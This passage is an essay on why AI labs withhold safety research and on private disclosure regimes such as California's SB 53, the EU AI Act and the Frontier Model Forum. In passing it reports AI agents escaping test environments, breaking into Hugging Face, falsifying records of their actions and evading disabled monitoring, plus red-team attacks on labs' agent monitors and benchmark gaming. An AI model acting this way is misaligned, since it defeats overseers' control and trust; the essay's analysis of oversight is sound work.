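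Liability to investors can encourage disclosure, but it doesn't guarantee a frank account. Nolan found Anthropic's filing startlingly candid, while Mowshowitz thought the company was playing the danger down a good deal and trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. They may both be right, since few companies mention human extinction to investors at all. A filing can also warn thoroughly about every kind of harm without describing any internal incidents.

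### Protecting labs that disclose

If labs withhold incidents partly because they might be used in court, lawmakers could limit that use. American law already does this in a few places. For example, a federal rule of evidence generally bars a plaintiff from using a company's repairs after an accident to prove that it had been negligent, because companies might otherwise delay repairs. But courts have often declined to extend this protection to a company's investigation of the accident, so a plaintiff could still use a lab's report on what had been wrong with its test environment, even if the rule protected the fix.

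Aviation has stronger legal protections for disclosure. Pilots can report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and a pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days will usually avoid a penalty. The NTSB's official crash reports can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so victims who sue have to prove their case from the underlying facts. The commenter who wanted OpenAI to accept an investigation like the NTSB's was asking only for the intrusive part of this arrangement. Labs might resist such investigations less if they also got the legal protections.

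Legal protection would matter most for a deep investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators of a serious incident should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data for similar behaviour and interview staff. The interviews would record what employees knew before the incident, which is what an opponent in court would most want to learn. This gives a lab's lawyers a reason to refuse such an investigation, even if its researchers support it.

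Legislators have proposed a similar exchange for ordinary documentation. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if the developers published model cards and design specifications. The protection would not cover recklessness. Because the bill deals with how a product works, a lab could probably meet most of its requirements without saying much about internal incidents.

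The main danger of any such protection is that a company could put every embarrassing fact into a protected report and then tell a court that none of them could be used as evidence. The aviation rule avoids much of this because it protects the report but not the facts in it. A law for AI could do the same, and could deny protection to companies that report late, leave out important incidents or ignore an earlier warning. It would still make it harder for people who had been harmed to win some cases, even if it led labs to disclose very little more.

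The rule for crash reports also covers only claims for damages. California's suit against OpenAI seeks penalties and court orders, so lawmakers would have to extend the rule to affect a case like it. If they did, Bonta could still sue over the break-in, but he could not quote OpenAI's October report on its disabled monitoring. He would have to establish the same facts from the company's records and witnesses, which he says OpenAI has so far been reluctant to provide.

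## The view that most unpublished work was never written up

Safety work may often go unpublished because nobody wrote it up, rather than because somebody at the lab decided to withhold it over competition, misuse or legal risk. A team finds something useful, builds it into the next model and starts on another problem without writing a paper.

### Why useful work goes unwritten

Suppose engineers adjust a classifier so that it wrongly blocks three harmless requests in 1,000 instead of four. They can decide whether to use the new version after one comparison on the company's own traffic. To publish it, they would have to test it against other methods, repeat the work on data they can release, and explain a system that outsiders have never seen. That might take months, and readers might fairly object that the idea was not new. A hundred such changes could make a product much safer even if none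 of them deserved a paper.

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a mid-2025 forum post that collected staff accounts, concludes that the time needed for publication and incremental results like these probably explain most of the safety research that labs leave unpublished. The post concedes this even though most of it is about less innocent motives.

Researchers without a commercial motive also leave work unwritten. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed 221 survey experiments that social scientists ran through one American programme. The scientists were 60 percentage points more likely to write up an experiment with strong results than one that found nothing. A lab that constantly tests its models must produce many null results, such as routine checks that find no problem.

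### The argument over OpenAI's unpublished work

The best-known public discussion of this began in July 2025, when Calvin French-Owen described his time at OpenAI. He had worked there for just over a year, during which the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people (Willison, 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*). He said that more people worked on safety than OpenAI's critics might expect, and that they focused more on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm, bioweapons and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), than on theoretical ones such as power-seeking. He added that most of this work was unpublished and that OpenAI should do more to publish it.

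Rauno Arike then asked on a forum what was stopping OpenAI. Leo Gao, a researcher there, replied that the company publishes most of its research on extreme risks and that "there just isn't that much" of it. He wrote that its unpublished work is usually about practical risks. He thought OpenAI valued putting safeguards into use more than writing papers for academics, and rewarded its staff accordingly. He said he had never met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks.

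Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, answered that he had met such resistance on a few projects. Gao then conceded that his own experience was probably unusual. Based on what people he trusted had told him, he thought OpenAI had probably blocked people from publishing on extreme risks in a number of cases, and that he had been lucky. He described himself as far more willing than most people to ignore incentives. He expected fewer promotions and less respect for doing the work he considered important, and warned that an average colleague who did the same might feel more pressure than he did.

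French-Owen and Gao can both be right. If most safety work at OpenAI is practical, and the practical work is what goes unpublished, the company could publish most of its research on extreme risks and still leave most of its safety work unpublished. That would also fit the tiny number of papers on moderation and filtering that Strauss and colleagues found.

However, French-Owen counted bioweapons as a practical risk, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats them as a possible source of severe harm. If Gao also classed bioweapons as a practical risk, his reassurance does not cover some of the most important safety work.

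Gao's account also suggests that the shortage starts before publication. A company that doesn't reward research on extreme risks will get less of it, and changing the publishing rules can't release studies that were never done. Adler's account is harder to interpret because he didn't describe the projects, and "pushback" could mean anything from a few irritating comments to a refusal.

### Approval makes writing more expensive

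Some former staff say OpenAI's review process became a burden. Miles Brundage, who had led its policy research, left in October 2024 after more than six years. He wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that OpenAI was now so prominent, and its publications reviewed from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He had helped write several versions of the company's publishing rules and thought some limits were reasonable, but for him they had "become too much". He also lacked time for research and wanted to be more independent, so his account doesn't fully support either side of this argument.

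An anonymous former OpenAI policy researcher in *On closed-door AI safety research* found it much harder to publish work that described a problem without a solution. Having to include a solution can make a paper take far more work. A researcher might document a problem in a month, while a solution might take years or be another team's responsibility.

OpenAI's economic research offers a parallel. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025 after concluding that publishing high-quality work had become difficult, according to a WIRED report excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. After Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote in a memo that OpenAI should not only raise problems but also "build the solutions". Kwon said he was not telling people to avoid hard subjects. OpenAI replied, in eWeek's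 *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, that its economic work covers possible disruptions as well as benefits.

These complaints come mainly from people who worked on policy and economics, where a paper can easily embarrass the company or help a regulator. Gao, who does technical research, reported much less trouble. Publishing may be harder in some subjects than others, though a handful of accounts isn't enough to establish that.

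Approval hurdles also blur the difference between work that a lab withheld and work that nobody wrote. Suppose a paper would take *w* weeks to write and clear, its author would give up *b* weeks of other work to see it appear, and the chance of approval is *q*. It is worth starting only if

*q* × *b* > *w*.

A researcher might be willing to spend ten weeks on a paper that takes six to write, if it were certain to be published. With a 90% chance of company approval, the expected benefit is worth nine weeks of work, so the researcher starts writing. With a 50% chance, it is worth only five, so the researcher works on something else. In that case the company never rejected the paper, and a colleague could truthfully say that nobody got round to writing it.

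Unclear rules can have the same effect. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff in autumn 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, and that it did not link the firings to their contact with METR. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had told him orally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.

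In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that staff had until then been able to disagree openly and consult outside safety organisations. They said their former colleagues were now afraid and "left guessing where the line is".

None of this was about getting a paper approved, and the three have an obvious grievance. Their description of the company before the firings supports the view that it was fairly open. But if they are right about the fear, researchers now have another reason to leave a borderline result in a private document, where it could go unpublished without OpenAI blocking it.

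### Free to publish, if someone has the time

Anthropic's researchers describe fewer obstacles. One lead researcher said in 2025 that staff were "generally very free to publish things", but that publishing took time from other work. Teams often "do some calculus", weighing how useful a result would be to others against the effort of publishing it. A senior colleague had said something similar in late 2023. *On closed-door AI safety research* records the impression, formed after that earlier conversation, that Anthropic also weighed the risk of misuse and the commercial cost, but leaned towards publishing.

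A participant in an earlier forum discussion had heard that Anthropic had a different bottleneck, which was review. Some work was probably fine to publish, but someone with enough context and discretion had to check it, and the few people who could were busy. He believed this, though he would not have been surprised if Anthropic was also slower when publishing would hurt its business. The evidence is second-hand, but this is a plausible way for finished work to stay private without anyone rejecting it. The shortage of reviewers only partly excuses the delay, since a company that wanted to review work faster could train more of them.

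### What happened when publishing got cheaper

If effort is the main barrier, then lowering it should bring more work out. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this with informal blogs.

Anthropic describes its Alignment Science Blog as a place for research notes and early findings that don't "warrant a full publication". The blog lists 11 entries for 2024, 37 for 2025 and 19 for the first seven months of 2026. Some are full papers and a few are recruitment notices, but others are small results that might otherwise have stayed inside the company. In one note from March 2025, researchers trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use paraphrased versions of its own written reasoning. Its performance did not fall, which is some evidence that the model had not been hiding information in the exact wording.

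The effort explanation predicts the jump in 2025. But the format can't account for all of it, because the Future of Life Institute's separate count of Anthropic's safety publications also rose that year. Anthropic may have done more research.

OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* started later, in December 2025, with an introduction and two technical posts. OpenAI promised that its posts would be rigorous, though not full papers, so they still take some work to write. The blog was still in use in 2026, when its front page featured a method for finding the data most worth using in safety tests and an essay in which Jakub Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

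In the comments on *Announcing*, the forum post about the launch, someone suggested that Google DeepMind start a similar blog if its researchers had time and Google's publication restrictions allowed it. A DeepMind researcher, whose team already posted on forums, replied that a separate site would mostly help the company's brand. But even informal publishing can create extra work. The first commenter recalled that one DeepMind paper got two posts, each for a different audience.

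The blogs have done less to bring out other kinds of work. Judging by their titles and summaries, Anthropic's entries since the start of 2025 are mostly experiments, evaluation tools and training methods, with some work on safeguards. None is mainly an account of an internal incident. *Teaching Claude Why* probably comes closest, since it discusses why earlier safety training failed. The blog belongs to a research team, and reporting incidents may be somebody else's job. But an incident note can be short, and engineers often write one for their colleagues anyway. The blog was available for short write-ups and this material still didn't appear there, so the effort of writing is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

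### Where effort is a poor explanation

The effort of writing up work can't explain why labs redact passages or withhold finished papers. Anthropic had already written the five passages it cut from its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and leaving them in would have taken less work than removing them and adding footnotes. The withheld papers include one on ChatGPT's vulnerabilities that Google DeepMind reportedly blocked and others held under DeepMind's six-month embargo.

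Some cases are mixed. Anthropic had to work out its answers to METR's two dozen questions about that sabotage report, but publishing most of the answers afterwards would have taken little more than editing. Writing a proper post-mortem of each of the more than 80 incidents OpenAI reported to California would be an enormous job, and nobody should expect it, but a table with a date and a sentence for each would take perhaps a few days.

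### How much of the gap could this explain?

Effort and incentives probably explain more than half of the projects that labs leave unpublished. Large companies do a lot of routine safety engineering, most of which wouldn't interest a journal, and even the labs' critics accept that much of it goes unwritten for mundane reasons. The share is probably far smaller if projects are weighted by how much their information would change an outsider's view of the risk. When METR's private reading changed its opinion of Anthropic's models or safeguards, Anthropic usually already had the relevant facts.

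Nobody outside the labs can put a percentage on this. One participant in the discussion of French-Owen's remark guessed that over 80% of the explanation was a mixture of motives such as competition, dangerous content and fear of criticism, but admitted having no way to confirm it. *On closed-door AI safety research* leans the other way on hardly more evidence. In the discussion of Anthropic, the man who had heard about the shortage of reviewers gave only a 17% chance that within four years it would be obvious to him that the company was strategically avoiding publication. He chose a low number partly because he expected the matter to stay unclear.

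Franco and colleagues could measure unwritten research because they had a complete list of the experiments people had run. No frontier lab has a public list of its safety projects. Even with such a list, somebody would have to decide whether a small change to a classifier and a two-year research programme each count as one project. The reasons for not writing up work also overlap. A report on a failed safeguard may be tedious to write, useful to attackers and embarrassing, and the researcher who never started writing it may not know which of these mattered most.

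A lab could settle much of this question without describing any of its safety projects, by publishing a yearly count of those it released, those nobody wrote up, those awaiting review and those it refused to publish.

The effort explanation should also become easier to test as AI takes over more of the work. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents could propose ideas and run experiments on one open alignment problem, and that they did better than human researchers. If agents can also write up the results, authors' time will limit publication much less. Somebody will still have to check that each result is correct and safe to release, so the queue for review may grow. But if routine safety work stays private even when writing it up takes almost no effort, the labs will find it hard to keep blaming a lack of time.

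## Whether private disclosure can stand in for publication

A lab with a good reason not to publish safety work can still report it to a government, warn its rivals, or show it to a reviewer who has promised confidentiality. Supporters of private disclosure think this provides most of the benefits of publication without giving a method to competitors or attackers. It can also be faster, since a lab can call a regulator the day it finds a problem, while a paper may take months to write and clear for release.

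Critics reply that the people a lab tells may be too few or too constrained to do much with the information. Publication also reaches people no lab would have thought to tell. The researchers who found that inoculation prompting can leave misbehaviour hidden from standard tests knew to look for it because the technique was public. If everyone working on it had described it only to a regulator, the regulator would have had to think of the same experiment to find the problem.

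Private disclosure suits some findings, and publication suits others. Only the maintainers of software can repair it, so someone who finds a flaw loses little by telling them alone. A claim that a model is safe is harder to handle privately, because experts don't agree on what would prove it. Cotra notes that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks. A regulator who received the scores in confidence would have the same difficulty interpreting them and could consult fewer people.

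### What California makes public and what it keeps

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, combines publication with private reporting. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), most of its duties fall on companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can publish these disclosures in a system card.

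The company can write very little and still comply. A California Assembly committee analysis pointed out that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risk. The law doesn't require them to explain how they trained the model.

SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid embarrassment. The company must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and must keep the full text for five years. It doesn't have to send that text to the state. A company can also avoid redacting anything by writing a summary that leaves out the embarrassing parts.

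Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow. Three of its four parts require actual harm, such as an injury caused by a model that has escaped control. The other part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

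The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only as deception. Some of OpenAI's agents worked on falsifying records of their actions, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could still dispute how much the falsification raised the risk of a catastrophe. Many smaller escapes would presumably fall outside the definition.

Large developers also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and researchers can't demand copies. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. The law has no procedure for warning another lab that might have the same fault. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly report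 on incidents, with the information anonymised and aggregated. The office's portal, on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, also accepts confidential reports from the public.

Staff who assess or manage these risks get some protection if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. No contract can prevent such a report. The permitted recipients do not include outside evaluators, so the protection would do little for an employee who took a concern to METR, the evaluator at the centre of the dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety staff.

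### Europe and New York

The European Union requires companies to tell officials more. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must manage "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

Under the Code's safety chapter, a company gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, its full safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the time it releases the model. The company can redact these copies only where national security law requires it to. In the model report, it has to justify the release and describe its evaluations and safeguards, with some randomly chosen examples of prompts and the model's replies. According to an extract quoted by METR, the Code also requires companies to define measurable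 tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

The public gets only a summary of the framework and the model report, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company can leave out from it sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

Under the Code, a company must file its first incident report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The AI Office can also request documentation of the main methods and design choices a company used to train its model. This is more than California requires but much less than the full details of the training. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines and its own evaluations of models. However,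 its officials must protect trade secrets, so they could not simply pass one company's training method to another.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has had to comply with it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

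### The laws in practice

SB 53's public disclosure requirements have already allowed outsiders to accuse a company of breaking the law. In September, Forlini (2026) reported on a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The complaint said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models. The group could make this accusation because anyone can compare OpenAI's framework with the documents it publishes, whereas nobody outside government can check the confidential summaries of internal risk in the same way.

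OpenAI also sent the European Commission a private incident report that the AI Act may not have required, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). The Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and the Hugging Face attack came from experimental models. But a company facing investigation has good reasons to cooperate beyond what the law requires, so one voluntary report is weak evidence of how labs would behave after a failure that nobody else had noticed.

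California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives a rare measure of how much more a government can learn than the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI had announced some of the 27 only recently, including six reported in mid-September in Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). That article also described OpenAI's new internal process for reporting safety problems.

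If the two totals use the same definition, private disclosure revealed about three times as many incidents as publication did. The larger total doesn't show that the state understood the incidents, because the state says OpenAI refused to give details of them all. The public knows that total only because the attorney general put it in a lawsuit. If OpenAI had disclosed the same incidents in confidential reports under SB 53, the public might eventually have seen them as part of an anonymous yearly figure.

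The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the competition law. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue under it. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 could still matter to the case.

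In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory incident reporting, independent assessment and evaluations before release, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. It also supported a measure that would require companies to undergo third-party safety reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Such rules would help outside researchers much less if the reports and reviews stayed confidential.

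### Telling rival labs

Another lab can often use a safety finding better than a regulator can, because it has its own models to fix. The main body for sharing findings between labs is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, threats such as attempts at misuse or unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

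The Forum's agreement could cover a new jailbreak, or a finding that a model had become dangerously good at biology. It doesn't obviously cover a better way to train an honest model, the sort of method critics accuse labs of withholding. The Forum has not published the full agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether members must share anything or what happens if they don't.

Little is known about how members use the Forum to share information. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were sharing information through it about Chinese companies that collected their models' answers to copy the models. A copy may lack the original's safeguards, so sharing this information has some value for safety. But it also protects the members' businesses, which gives them a reason to cooperate that doesn't apply to most safety research.

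The members fund the Forum, and people who follow AI safety disagree about whether it is independent enough to press them. Some industry bodies mainly provide good publicity, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has real power. American nuclear operators set it up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 to inspect plants and spread lessons among them. It keeps its ratings confidential, but insurers take them into account, so a badly run plant pays more for insurance. The Forum has no known equivalent of those inspections or penalties. AI labs also have more to fear from helping one another than power companies did, because each power company had its own local customers, and rivals that share too much can break competition law.

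Labs can also cooperate directly when they want to, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 when they ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's models. But they published the results, so this was not a substitute for publication.

### Reviewers and researchers

Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in safeguards that the public could not have tested. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of updates. These exercises are probably the best evidence for private disclosure, because the labs could learn of the vulnerabilities and fix them without revealing them to attackers.

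Secrecy also made METR's wider work harder. The METR employee who wrote *total research transparency would be nice* had helped run its study of four companies. The reviewers had to justify each request by showing a clear connection to misalignment, so they had little chance of finding a problem they had not already imagined. They couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff checked the answers. A friend of the employee compared this to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of doors that might be unlocked.

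For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss everything the companies had provided. Once the companies finished their redactions and the group could consult more people, those people raised many new considerations. In METR's first three-week exercise attacking a lab's monitoring, only one employee knew the details, and he had to avoid revealing them in meetings with his manager. An expert in that position can find flaws but can't easily ask a colleague whether the flaws matter.

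Each reviewer also gives attackers another place from which to steal confidential material. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

The employee's preferred alternative comes from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a deal in which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together. The public could see almost anything that a lab's researchers could see, and outsiders could run the same experiments, but model weights and customer data would stay protected. The employee concedes that this would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China, and expects the world to adopt a more limited arrangement based on outside auditing.

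Strauss and colleagues propose a more modest change for products already in use. They want researchers to have structured access to training and fine-tuning data, and to records such as logs of model behaviour. AI monitoring software already collects much of this in fairly standard forms, so a company could give approved researchers access without building everything from scratch. Strauss and colleagues think legal safe harbours are probably necessary too, because the records may expose a company to lawsuits.

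This would fill a gap in the new laws. A chatbot that gives thousands of patients slightly bad advice might never cause a "critical safety incident", but researchers could find the pattern in its logs. They would need strong privacy rules and the freedom to publish what they found, because legal protection without that freedom would mostly benefit the company. Strauss and colleagues complain that existing academic partnerships often require the company's approval before publication.

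METR's preliminary note of June 2025 suggested sharing information with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries where publication would go too far, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. METR recognised that disclosure rules might leak commercial secrets or encourage companies not to look for risks. In 2026 it made a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the danger of losing control of AI. Its president, Chris Painter (2026), made a similar case in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, saying that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do.

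The table compares who currently receives the four kinds of work that labs most often withhold.

| | California | EU AI Office | Frontier Model Forum | Invited reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production recipes | No duty to share them | General description of training, on request | Not clearly covered | Selected details, if the lab agrees |
| Incidents | Critical ones, within 15 days | Serious ones, within 2 to 15 days | Threats and flaws, with no public deadline | When the lab invites them, often weeks later |
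| Safeguard details | General account in the public framework | Fuller account, usually by a model's release | Flaws, but not clearly designs | Direct testing, usually over a few weeks |
| Capability-adjacent findings | Risk summaries at release, or every three months for internal use | In the model report, if they affect systemic risk | Dangerous capabilities, with no public deadline | Answers to specific questions, over weeks or months |
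| May the recipients speak? | To other parts of government; yearly totals from 2027 | Only within confidentiality rules | Terms not public | Usually, after the lab has made redactions |

Production recipes are the hardest to learn about through any of these routes. Incident reporting has the clearest deadlines, but the people best placed to prevent a repeat often work at other labs, and neither California nor the EU has to tell them about the incident.

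### What would settle the disagreement

No lab has publicly described a case in which it shared an unpublished safety method with a rival that then used it in a released model. One documented case would make the argument for private disclosure much stronger. The two companies could prove it happened without revealing the method by letting a reviewer inspect dated records and publicly report how long adoption took and whether the rival's model became safer. The Frontier Model Forum could also publish how many warnings its members exchange each year and how many led a member to change something.

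Researchers could compare how quickly labs adopt published methods and privately shared ones. Inoculation prompting is public, so they could survey labs on whether they use it and how soon they started. Labs would have a better excuse for not publishing if privately shared methods spread just as quickly, but the case for publication would be stronger if rivals ignored those methods or never received them.

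The best test of whether private disclosure of incidents can replace publication is whether similar incidents keep happening. Suppose a lab tells a regulator that its agents escaped through a particular kind of flaw in a test environment. The report worked if other labs soon close similar gaps, but if another lab's agents escape the same way six months later, somebody should have warned that lab. Agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI have already escaped from tests, so an investigator with access to both companies' records could start looking for repeated causes now.

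Finding out whether private review catches mistakes would take longer. A lab could give the same confidential evidence to two teams that are not allowed to confer, then publish it once it was no longer sensitive. If outside researchers found serious errors that both teams had missed, that would suggest a small group of reviewers is a poor replacement for open criticism. Some of the evidence could come from material redacted under SB 53, which requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. A training detail that Anthropic or OpenAI cut in 2026 may be of very little use to a rival by 2031, and researchers could then check whether there had been good reason to withhold it.
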